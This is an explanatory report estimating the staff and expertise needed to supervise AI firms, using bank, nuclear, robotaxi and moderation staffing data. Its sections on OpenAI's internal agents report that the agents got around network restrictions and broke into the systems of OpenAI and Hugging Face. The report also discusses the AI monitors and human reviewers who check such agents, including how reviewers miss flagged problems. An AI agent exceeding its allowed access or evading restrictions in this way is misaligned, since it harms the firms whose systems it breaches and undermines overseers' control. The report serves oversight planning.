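# What it costs to supervise an AI deployment, measured in staff and expertise per firm

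## What supervisors do and how their labor is counted

Supervision is the continuing oversight of a firm by outsiders who may demand information from it and use their own judgment about what to do next. Governments supervise banks this way and apply versions of this approach to nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines. Supervision differs from regulation, which means writing the rules, and from punishing firms that break them. Bank supervisors check that a bank obeys the rules, but much of their job concerns practices that no specific rule forbids and that could still make the bank fail.

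Laws and company promises now extend supervision to artificial intelligence. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that in September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Keeping such a promise requires staff. Bank, nuclear and drug regulators have long records of how many people their supervision has required. AI has almost no such records, so anyone estimating the staff needed to supervise an AI firm has to start from the older ones and work out which parts apply to AI.

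### The tasks

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Wills writes that supervisors have two defining powers. They can gather information by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings, and interviewing employees at any level. They also have discretionary authority, which ranges from giving informal advice to requiring changes, delaying launches, and imposing formal penalties. How supervisors use these powers day to day is less clear, partly because much of the work is confidential.

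The fullest public description of supervisors' work comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the branch of the US central bank that supervises many of the country's largest financial firms. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with the New York Fed's staff and on internal records of their hours in 2014. The examiners (the employees who review a bank's records, controls and decisions) spend much of their time reading. Banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the examiners can ask for any other document the bank produces. Nobody can study all of it closely, so they look mainly for what has changed.

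Examiners also meet with the bank's managers, either on a schedule or when a question comes up. A typical question is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same question, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

When something looks wrong, or when the team doesn't understand part of the business, the team examines that subject in depth. Examiners begin a formal examination with a letter requesting documents and a memo setting out the questions. They then test individual transactions, write up their findings, present them to the bank in a meeting and send a report. Colleagues vet each stage. Teams often prefer a less formal version because they can start it sooner. In 2014, these deeper projects, including those that covered several banks at once, took up about 76 full-time staff at the New York Fed. Routine monitoring took up about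 113, although that figure includes some work that was not supervision.

Reviewing new products before launch is nearly the whole job for drug reviewers but a smaller part of the job for bank supervisors. For an AI developer, the product would be a new model or a large update to an existing one.

Incidents create less predictable work. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains. After the report, someone still has to establish what happened and whether it could happen again.

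Supervisors also have to follow up on the corrections they demand. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued its largest firms about 1,340 "matters requiring attention", the mildest kind of formal demand, and 160 more urgent ones. Only about 20 cases led to a formal enforcement action. By the end of that period, the firms had resolved about half of the mild demands, taking 1.4 years on average, and the rest had been open for an average of 1.7 years. For each demand, supervisors must review the bank's plan, check that the fix works and judge whether it will last, so an examination that finds many problems creates work for years afterwards.

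### Who oversees, and whom

Three groups of people may do some of these tasks for an AI system, and a headcount that mixes the groups means very little. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the groups by their independence from the developer.

The firm's own staff see the most and can act fastest, but the firm pays them and decides whether they may stop anything. Outside evaluators have access because the firm hires or invites them. Some, called embedded evaluators, now work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. The law gives public supervisors their access, and the firm cannot withdraw it.

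Public supervisors and private evaluators have overlapping skills, so *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) can reasonably compare the AI Office's expertise with that of METR, a private organization that evaluates frontier models. Their powers differ, however. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Only the public bodies therefore supervise in the full sense, though evaluators may save them some work.

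The firms include frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and deployers, which use an AI system in their own work, whether or not they built it. A hospital that buys software to read scans, for example, is a deployer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or their uses. Rosenbacke and colleagues would put the same questions to deployers as well, because they expect harm to occur there first.

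Staffing needs depend heavily on whether supervisors oversee frontier developers or deployers. There are a handful of frontier developers, so a small agency could assign a team to each. Spending 40 hours a year, one person's working week, on each of 10,000 deployers would take 400,000 hours, or about 270 people.

### Why supervise AI developers at all

Wills argues that governments don't yet know enough to write rigid rules for AI, because rules written today would soon be out of date and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Supervision lets a government watch and build expertise, and hold off on such rules until it knows more. In Wills's design, a statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and spread good safety practice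 from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a license. They would also learn about unannounced capabilities and a developer's private use of its own models, which a check at product launch would miss.

Wills recommends supervision only for some industries. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the post, sets three conditions: no other kind of regulation can meet the objective, the objective outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could actually achieve it. Under supervision, officials may act arbitrarily, firms may not know how to comply, and the secrets supervisors hold make them a target for hackers. Supervisors may also be captured, meaning they come to serve the interests or share the outlook of the firms they supervise.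 Wills thinks none of these dangers is a strong enough reason to reject supervision. The third condition seems the hardest to settle in the abstract, since it depends on whether a government can find enough capable people.

The number of staff that supervision needs depends on whether it is continuous and whether it is dedicated, two features that are easy to confuse. Supervision is *continuous* when information reaches the supervisor all year rather than only at a yearly inspection or a product launch. It is *dedicated* when particular staff are assigned to one firm. Software that scans every trade on a stock exchange gives continuous oversight without a dedicated team. The New York Fed had continuous oversight of its largest banks before 2011, but its specialists in particular risks moved from bank to bank. After a reorganization that year, the share of these specialists who spent at least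 two-thirds of their time on a single firm rose from under 5 percent to over 30 percent.

The case for continuous supervision of AI is that a firm can prepare for an inspection it expects, and that danger may arise between releases, while a developer is using an unreleased model to build the next one. The case for dedicated staff is that a large developer is complex and takes a long time to understand. Assigning staff to a single firm is the expensive part. It also brings them closer to the firm, which makes capture more likely, and it can cause them to miss problems that arise between firms. It is practical only where there are few firms and a failure would do great harm, which fits frontier developers much better than deployers.

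### From hours to people

The standard unit of labor is the full-time equivalent, or FTE, which is one person's full working year. Two people who each spend half the year supervising a bank count as one FTE.

However, leave, training and administration take up part of every working year, and productive hours are what remains. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the rule that sets what the agency charges the nuclear industry, uses 1,481 productive hours per FTE, down from 1,507 the year before. A 40-hour week all year round would be 2,080 hours, so nearly 30 percent of paid time is not counted as productive.

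Direct hours are narrower still. They include only time spent examining a particular firm, site or application, and exclude management, legal, technical and office support. When one project covers several firms, someone has to divide its hours among them. This matters at the New York Fed, where about half of the teams' work covers more than one firm.

With those definitions the basic formula is:

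**direct FTE = sum over tasks of (number per year × hours each) ÷ productive hours per FTE**

Support staff come on top. Take an invented supervisor with a single AI developer to watch:

| Task | Number per year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a monthly report | 12 | 40 | 480 |
| Meeting the firm's staff | 50 | 6 | 300 |
| Examining one subject in depth | 2 | 700 | 1,400 |
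| Reviewing a new product | 3 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Following up an incident | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Checking a correction | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| **All tasks** | | | **3,980** |

Dividing 3,980 by 1,481 gives 2.7 direct FTE. If every two direct staff need one person in support, the total is about 4. Dividing by 2,080 instead, which doesn't account for holidays, would give 1.9 direct FTE, a large underestimate.

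Some of the inputs are outside the supervisor's control. With 50 incidents in the year instead of 5, the same developer needs 4.5 direct FTE. The formula also gives a yearly average, but work does not arrive evenly. If all three product reviews fell in one month, they would occupy nearly ten people for that month.

The cost of supervision also depends on which labor the hourly rate includes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges most firms $337 an hour, which covers direct staff, management, support and overhead. Applicants with advanced reactor designs can pay a reduced rate of $154, which covers only the salaries and benefits of direct staff in reactor safety. The hypothetical year of work would cost $1.34 million at the higher rate and $0.61 million at the lower one. The higher rate already includes support staff, so adding them separately would count them twice.

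### Four units that do not compare

Evidence on supervisory labor in established regimes comes in four forms. Bank supervisors report people per firm. Nuclear regulators report hours per site, including the hours of resident inspectors, who work permanently at the plant. Drug and device regulators count hours per application. Regulatory sandboxes, which let selected firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's guidance, are measured in staff per participant.

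These figures are not directly comparable. Converting hours per site to people per firm requires knowing how many sites the firm runs. A plant that takes 2,962 hours a year needs two direct FTE, so a firm that owns three such plants needs six. Hours per application depend on how often a firm applies, and a company that files nothing this year adds nothing to the count even if millions of people take its drugs. A sandbox participant who stays six months uses half the labor of one who stays a year with the same staff.

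Eisenbach and colleagues caution that the bank figures rely on employees to report their own hours and decide which category each hour belongs in. FTE figures can also mislead when they cover a short period. Stein and colleagues estimate that having experts attack one frontier model to expose its dangers could take 10 to 100 FTE for a month if the risks prove high. Averaged over a year, that is 0.8 to 8.3 FTE per model.

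### What would make oversight meaningful

All of these units measure effort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do AI research, distinguishes an organization's capacity for oversight, such as skilled people and tools, from the oversight it achieves, and compares the oversight achieved with how much the situation demands. An organization can have the capacity but not use it, either to save money or through neglect. A staffing figure therefore needs to be paired with a test of the oversight achieved, and a reasonable test is whether supervisors can find problems the firm did not report, understand them, and get them corrected in time.

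A supervisor's first task is to find incidents, because companies don't report all of them. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about the scope of the EU reporting duty may be part of the reason.

Supervisors can see evidence of a problem without understanding it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not grasp what it meant until an audit in July. The engineers were insiders with full access, so outsiders with less access would probably not have been quicker, unless looking for such things was their whole job.

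Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did worst at getting problems corrected in time before the bank failed in March 2023. In a review of its own conduct, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to get the ones they did identify fixed quickly. The bank ended 2022 with 31 open supervisory findings. Six of them, all from November 2021, concerned its ability to meet withdrawals and were still open when it collapsed.

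Staffing was part of the problem. The Federal Reserve assembled a new team for the bank only after it grew into a stricter category, and across the whole system supervisory headcount fell by 3 percent from 2016 to 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. But staff also described pressure to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a tougher measure over its information technology, then dropped it because they believed policymakers would not pursue it. It is not clear that more examiners would have changed this. The Federal Reserve's internal quality reviewers also missed the problem, rating the program responsible for the bank "Strong" for 2022.

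For AI, correcting a problem "in time" probably means correcting it much sooner. A correction that takes 1.4 years, the New York Fed's average, could easily take longer than the model stays in use. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. They would also count how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, which they consider more informative than the number of times anyone shut a system down.

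## The staff a firm needs to oversee its own AI system

Outside supervisors rarely watch a product directly. Bank examiners work largely from the bank's own reports, and an outside supervisor at an AI firm would likewise mostly check whether the firm's own oversight works. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside assessors begin with the developer's own work to monitor its internal AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), restrict what those agents can reach, and test whether its models behave as intended.

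Any count of the staff needed starts with the firm's own, because if a firm has too few people to investigate its own alarms, its supervisors must either do some of that work or make the firm hire. Supervisors have no accepted staffing ratio to hold a firm to. The US standards agency NIST (2026) describes best practices for monitoring AI systems after release as nascent.

### What the EU AI Act asks for, and what the Commission thought it would cost

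The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers. Under Article 14, the provider, which builds the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

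Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system in use and keep its logs for at least six months. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 sets a general staffing level, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

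In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the time spent on human oversight would cost a deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At an assumed labor cost of €40 an hour, that covers 125 to 200 hours, or roughly a tenth of a full-time employee's year. In the supporting study, Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of human oversight at just under €8,000 for an average system costing €170,000. For a firm that didn't already meet any of the act's requirements, they estimated that meeting all of them would cost about 17 percent of the system's price.

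Critics mostly argued about the total cost. Mueller, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, predicted in 2021 that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Laurer, Renda and Yeung replied that this estimate applied the 17 percent figure too broadly, since the figure applies only to high-risk systems and to firms that do none of the required work already.

Oversight work grows with use, a more basic problem that neither side dwelt on. Suppose a hospital's software reads 200 scans a day and a doctor spends one extra minute checking each result. The checks take 1,217 hours a year, or 0.8 FTE, and cost about €49,000 at the same hourly rate. A system that helps with a few dozen decisions a year might cost far less to oversee than the Commission's figure.

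### How the flag rate sets the headcount

Most firms cannot check every output, so a filter of some kind flags a share of them for people to review. The number of reviewers needed on a given day is:

**reviewers = (events per day × share flagged × minutes per review) ÷ minutes one reviewer works per day**

An event can be a payment, a conversation or a single action by an agent. The robotaxi industry provides a realistic value for the last term, the minutes of active work per shift. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the staff who remotely assist their driverless vehicles, and all seven, including Aurora (2026), replied by letter. May Mobility reported 415 minutes (6 hours and 55 minutes) of active work per shift.

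The table uses an invented system with 100,000 events a day and five minutes per review. The last column converts daily reviewers into full-time equivalents (FTE), assuming the system runs every day of the year and each employee has 1,481 productive hours a year.

| Share flagged | Alerts per day | Reviewers per day | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 12 | 21 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 60 | 103 |
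| 10% | 10,000 | 120 | 205 |

The headcount is equally sensitive to every term in the numerator, but the flag rate is the easiest to change. A firm can cut it tenfold in an afternoon by raising the threshold for an alert, whereas cutting a five-minute review to 30 seconds would leave too little time for a real review. Raising the threshold saves the firm salaries, but more real problems go unflagged, and other people may bear much of the harm. A supervisor who asks only how many reviewers a firm employs and whether they keep up with the alerts would miss the change.

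Firms can also filter an AI system's actions in stages. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a commercial monitor for coding agents that first applies fixed rules, such as approving any action that only reads data. In Apollo's own traffic, 55 percent of actions need no check beyond these rules. A fast, cheap language model then screens the rest and escalates when in doubt. At that rate, a firm with 100,000 actions a day would have 45,000 left after the first stage. To leave people with only 100 alerts, the later stages would have to clear all but one in 450.

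Another approach is to decide in advance which kinds of work need human approval. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes this for AI-written code at banks and other regulated firms. People would approve both the plan and the release for 5 to 15 percent of tasks, such as changes to the rules for approving loans. They would approve only the release for another 15 to 25 percent, and the remaining 60 to 80 percent would go live without human review. Kang modeled these shares rather than measuring them at a real firm. If approving both the plan and the release takes an hour and approving only the release takes ten minutes, a firm with 1,000 tasks a day would need roughly 11 reviewers at the low end of Kang's ranges and 28 at the high end.

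Some firms already let certain changes through without a reviewer. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. Of those surveyed, 56 percent said they allow some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or plan to within a year, down from 75 percent in July. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered, but if it is real, firms are planning for more human review than they were in July.

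### People per robotaxi and per platform

Waymo has published some of the clearest figures on how many people support a deployed system. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staff hours a week, or an average of less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

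A firm must employ several people to keep one seat filled around the clock. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, uses 12-hour shifts and alternates between three and four days a week. Each person therefore averages 42 of the week's 168 hours, so each seat takes four people before allowing for leave and training. At 1,481 productive hours per person a year, it takes 5.9. Waymo's 70 seats would then need roughly 280 to 410 employees, or one for every 7 to 11 cars. This is an estimate because Waymo treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, and it excludes the agents' trainers and supervisors.

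According to Waymo's letter to Markey, so few people are enough because the agents don't watch the cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to the next free agent with the right certification, who usually answers within seconds. The car keeps driving itself meanwhile, resolves most questions before the answer arrives, and can reject the advice. In the formula's terms, the car does its own flagging, so it sends no request when it makes a mistake without detecting anything unusual. The ratio of one to 43 is therefore a poor guide for systems that often make mistakes without flagging them.

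All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen materially as its software improved. Motional, another of the seven, says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now, though that drop in share doesn't show that total interactions fell.

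When a company has too few staff to handle requests for help, it can reduce the number of requests as well as add people. Zoox, a robotaxi operator, tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they are stretched, it can make fewer cars available, call in more staff or move work to another center. Regulators can also require a certain ratio of staff to cars. According to a commentator quoted by Human Progress, China long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, a rule it has since loosened. Under that rule, Waymo's fleet would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

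Content moderation is a second case where staffing has been measured. Software and users flag posts on a social network, and people judge many of the doubtful ones. In its first transparency report under the EU's Digital Services Act, published in 2023, TikTok said it had 6,125 people moderating content for the EU. That was about one moderator for every 22,000 of its roughly 134 million monthly users there.

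The number of staff per AI system ranges from a tenth of a person in the Commission's estimate to hundreds at Waymo and thousands at TikTok. An average would be useless, so a supervisor would do better to ask each firm for the four numbers in the formula.

### AI monitors inside frontier developers

Frontier developers have too much material for people to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, they left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each transcript were a million tokens long, one person would need 44 working years to read all those from this one incident.

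Developers have therefore handed most of the reading to AI. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, a post from the model evaluator Apollo Research, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents developers use internally. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. The UK's AI Security Institute also says, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that it is typical for one frontier agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. Whether these monitors can be trusted is a separate question from how many staff a firm still needs alongside them.

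A firm still needs staff to review the activity its monitor flags and to test the monitor itself. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual process at companies that check transcripts after the agent has acted. A monitor flags suspicious activity, and human reviewers then examine it, judge whether it is concerning and decide what to do. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to look like the work of an AI trying to cause harm. People have to write convincing attacks and keep writing new ones as the agents change.

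People who aren't counted as oversight staff do some of this work. OpenAI has a monitor that can pause an agent's session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the agent may continue. Because the user assigned the task, they understand the work better than a stranger would, but they also want it finished, which gives them a reason to let the agent continue without checking carefully.

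Nobody outside an AI company can yet tell how well its human reviewers perform. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks get past later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which proves little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything on the subject. It asks developers to disclose, among other things, what share of their agents' output they monitor, how many synthetic attacks reach reviewers and how many of those the reviewers escalate. It does not ask how many reviewers there are or how long they spend on each alert, and without those figures a supervisor can't tell whether a poor result comes from a bad monitor or from too few people.

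### Whether reviewers notice

The formula assumes that reviewers will recognize any real problem they look at. Research on other kinds of checking suggests they may miss some, especially when problems are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target object. When half the images contained a target, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets. When only 1 percent did, they missed 30 percent, partly because they gave up the search sooner. Real problems can easily be this rare in alert queues. Suppose that 10 of the invented system's 100,000 daily events are harmful and that the monitor flags 1 percent of all events, including those ten. Reviewers then have to find the ten among 1,000 alerts. Each reviewer checks 83 alerts a day and on average sees less than one harmful event. If reviewers missed harmful events at the volunteers' 30 percent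 rate, they would miss three of the ten. Their rate may be different, since reading logs differs from scanning pictures and trained staff may do better than volunteers.

Reviewers miss more when they hurry. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read abdominal scans at their normal pace and at about twice that pace. The share of reports with a major miss rose from 10 to 27 percent at the faster pace. The experiment was small, but it is relevant to firms because shortening reviews is the easiest way to save on staff. Halving the review time in the invented system would cut the daily staff from 12 to 6, but no staffing figure would show the additional missed problems.

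People also tend to defer to the machine they are checking. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 45 percent. Staff may defer in the same way to AI monitors that attach an explanation or a verdict to each alert.

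The people overseeing an AI system can also introduce errors. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car was supposed to reject unsafe advice but did not.

Firms can address lapses in attention, but doing so takes staff time. May Mobility gives its remote staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Kang suggests tracking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change anything, since a reviewer who approves everything in seconds has probably stopped reading. Planting synthetic attacks in the real queue measures attention more directly, because the firm knows which alerts its reviewers should have escalated. Adding 50 planted cases to the 1,000 daily alerts would raise the share worth escalating from 1 percent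 to nearly 6 percent and take a little over half of an extra reviewer's day.

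## Examiners assigned to each bank

A large US bank employs its own risk managers and auditors, and government examiners check their work. Three federal agencies share this job. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks, including the country's four biggest. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks.

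The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington makes policy, while its twelve regional Reserve Banks, including the New York Fed, employ most of the examiners. Anyone judging the recent staff cuts has to distinguish between the Board and the Reserve Banks.

### The supervisory year

The New York Fed's supervisors follow a yearly plan. The senior officer who heads a bank's team lists the bank's greatest risks and proposes which subjects the team should examine in depth. For the largest banks, a committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities and reviews the plans twice a year. The bank never sees its plan. Eisenbach and colleagues write that supervisors often have more work than they have time or staff to do, so planning partly means choosing what to leave out.

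Each member of the team follows a different part of the bank. Financial analysts study its earnings and capital and meet its chief financial officer. Business line specialists learn how each major division makes its money. Corporate function specialists cover governance and track the corrections the bank owes. Each risk specialist is an expert in one kind of risk, such as bad loans or flawed mathematical models. The team is particularly interested in reports written for senior managers and directors, because they show what the bank's decision makers knew.

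Regulators examine single banks in depth and also run annual programs that cover many banks at once. In one of these programs, which covered 33 firms in 2016, the Federal Reserve tests whether banks have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. If the Federal Reserve objected to a bank's capital plan, it could restrict the bank's dividends.

Each year the team summarizes its findings in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Senior officials review the ratings of all the largest banks together to keep standards consistent across regions. A poor rating can stop a bank from merging or opening branches, so banks have a reason to fix problems even when no rule requires it. If a bank ignores the milder demands for correction, supervisors can move to a written agreement and then to a public order, with fines for breaking it.

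The process for the largest banks now looks more formal than it did in 2014, when a team could issue a demand after a quick, informal review. According to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, findings and ratings generally come from examinations, not monitoring. A problem noticed in a monthly report therefore usually requires an examination before the bank has to act, which probably raises the hours spent on each demand.

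### How many people one bank takes

Eisenbach and colleagues found that in 2014 the New York Fed's teams for its largest firms averaged 12 full-time-equivalent staff, ranging from 8 to 21. Risk specialists added another 9 on average, ranging from 2 to 18, which brought the average total to about 21 per firm.

Those people also needed support staff. The New York Fed's whole supervision group had about 675 staff, and roughly one in five worked in management, operations or policy, a share that includes some trainees. Adding support staff in the same proportion brings the typical total to about 26 per firm.

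A current count would be harder to make. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025) describes a dedicated team for each of the largest firms, plus five programs that cover subjects such as capital and liquidity (a bank's ability to meet withdrawals) across all the firms. Counting only the dedicated teams would miss much of the labor.

A count of the Federal Reserve's examiners would also miss the other agencies' staff. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 40 examiners from the New York Fed and 70 staff from the OCC worked inside JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank. The OCC's staff made up nearly two-thirds of that total, which leaves out the FDIC, the securities regulator and state officials. The agencies' work overlaps less than these numbers might suggest, because the law requires the Federal Reserve to rely on the other agencies' examination reports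 as far as possible. A lone supervisor without such reports would need a bigger team than the Federal Reserve's to do the same job.

According to the same newspaper, even 110 people left gaps in supervision, as none of them worked in the offices of the investment unit whose London traders lost about $6 billion that year.

Dedicated examiners can work away from the bank. The New York Fed's teams for the largest firms spent about 90 percent of their hours on site in the decade before 2014 and about 55 percent in 2014. The share fell because examiners could increasingly read the banks' systems remotely and the New York Fed wanted them to share information and stay independent. The OCC started its own resident examiner program in the 1990s. American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks* describes a proposal to bring those examiners together in shared offices too,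 partly so they could compare practices at different banks.

### What the average hides

The OCC had the equivalent of 3,482 full-time staff and spent $1.30 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. It supervised 961 national banks and savings associations and 49 branches and agencies of foreign banks. That comes to 3.4 full-time staff and $1.29 million per institution, or about $374,000 per full-time position, including overhead. About 94 percent of the money comes from fees that the OCC charges the banks twice a year, and the rest is mostly investment income, with nothing from taxpayers.

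Hardly any bank gets 3.4 people. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) provides the best evidence on how supervisors divide their time. It uses the hours that Federal Reserve staff recorded at about 770 holding companies between 1998 and 2014. The table converts the paper's averages into FTE at 1,481 productive hours a year, the nuclear regulator's figure, and adds the New York Fed's 2014 teams for comparison.

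| Firms | Hours per firm per year | FTE per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Holding companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets | about 300 | 0.2 |
| All holding companies in the study | about 1,500 | 1.0 |
| Holding companies with more than $10 billion | about 4,500 | 3.0 |
| The New York Fed's largest firms in 2014 | about 31,000 | 21 |

The largest firms get about a hundred times as much labor as the smaller ones. The study excludes banks with less than $1 billion in assets, which probably get even less. The figures in the first three rows are somewhat low because they leave out hours that staff did not record against a particular bank.

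Because most banks are small, an average across institutions mostly reflects small banks, while an average weighted by assets mostly reflects the largest ones. In 2015, eight US holding companies held nearly 60 percent of the banking system's assets, according to the Federal Reserve (2015). Someone planning supervision should therefore start from the last row of the table for a handful of very large firms, or from the first row for thousands of small ones.

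### Whether more hours make a bank safer

Supervisors spend over three times as many hours on banks with the worst ratings as on those with the best. This makes it hard to tell from raw figures whether supervision works, since a simple comparison could suggest that examiners cause banks to fail.

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend avoided this problem by using three differences in hours that had nothing to do with a bank's own condition. A bank gets less attention when other banks in its region need more. The largest bank in a region gets more attention than a bank of the same size that isn't the largest in its region. Small, simple banks with good ratings may go two years between examinations, so the hours spent on them rise and fall on a schedule.

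Their model of a bank's chance of distress in the following year can be written, in simplified form, as:

**probability of distress = Φ(R − γ × (ln H − α × ln A))**

Here R is how risky the bank is, H is the hours supervisors spend on it, and A is its assets. The number γ measures how much supervision helps, α measures how fast the work grows with the bank's size, and Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns the resulting score into a probability.

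Because the formula uses the logarithm of hours, only proportional changes matter. Going from 300 hours to 600 improves a bank's score as much as going from 30,000 to 60,000, so each extra examiner adds less than the one before. α is estimated at about 0.6, so a bank ten times as large needs only about four times as many hours for the same effect, but actual hours rose almost in proportion to assets. The authors infer that supervisors worry disproportionately about the largest banks, as one would expect if their failure would do the most damage to everyone else.

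Doubling the hours at a bank lowered its chance of severe stress the next year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. For the banks with the worst ratings, the reduction was 8 points. "Severe stress" means the bank failed or got a rating of 4 or 5, so the measure is partly circular, since supervisors assign the ratings. But the effects were similarly large for outright failures and very low profits, which supervisors don't decide.

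Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared the largest banks in a region with similar banks elsewhere. Their results suggest that banks with 20 percent more supervisory hours have earnings that are 9 to 10 percent less volatile. The closely watched banks also had 15 to 25 percent lower shares of bad loans.

These effects look large compared with what supervision costs. Raising the Federal Reserve's supervision budget by 1 percent would have cost $16 million in 2017. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend estimate that the extra hours would lower the chance of a bank failing by 0.012 percentage points. A failure destroys about 12 percent of a bank's assets, and the supervised companies held $19 trillion, so the expected saving is:

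**0.00012 × 0.12 × $19 trillion ≈ $270 million**

If the OCC and the FDIC also had to grow by 1 percent, the cost would be $47 million, still far below the benefit. The weak point in this calculation is the 0.012, which is an average over a sample in which about four banks in five have less than $10 billion in assets. Most of the $19 trillion belongs to very large banks, and nobody can measure the effect well for them because they so rarely fail. On the other hand, the saving leaves out the harm that one failure does to other banks and to the economy. Even if the true reduction were only a fifth as large, the benefit would slightly exceed the cost.

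### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other in March 2023, and official reviews found problems with the staffing of the teams that supervised both. The FDIC reported in *FDIC's Supervision of Signature Bank* (2023) that an average of about 40 percent of the posts for examining large banks in its New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff since 2020. It had trouble filling the team assigned to Signature, and some of the examiners on that team lacked the experience to oversee a bank that was changing so fast. The FDIC still blamed the failure mainly on poor management at the bank.

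Silicon Valley Bank's failure is harder to blame on too few examiners, because the danger signs were easy to see. Tarullo lists them in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* The bank had quadrupled in size in a few years. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured, about twice the industry's share, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. It had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and it had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. Bank analysts outside the government knew about its bond losses.

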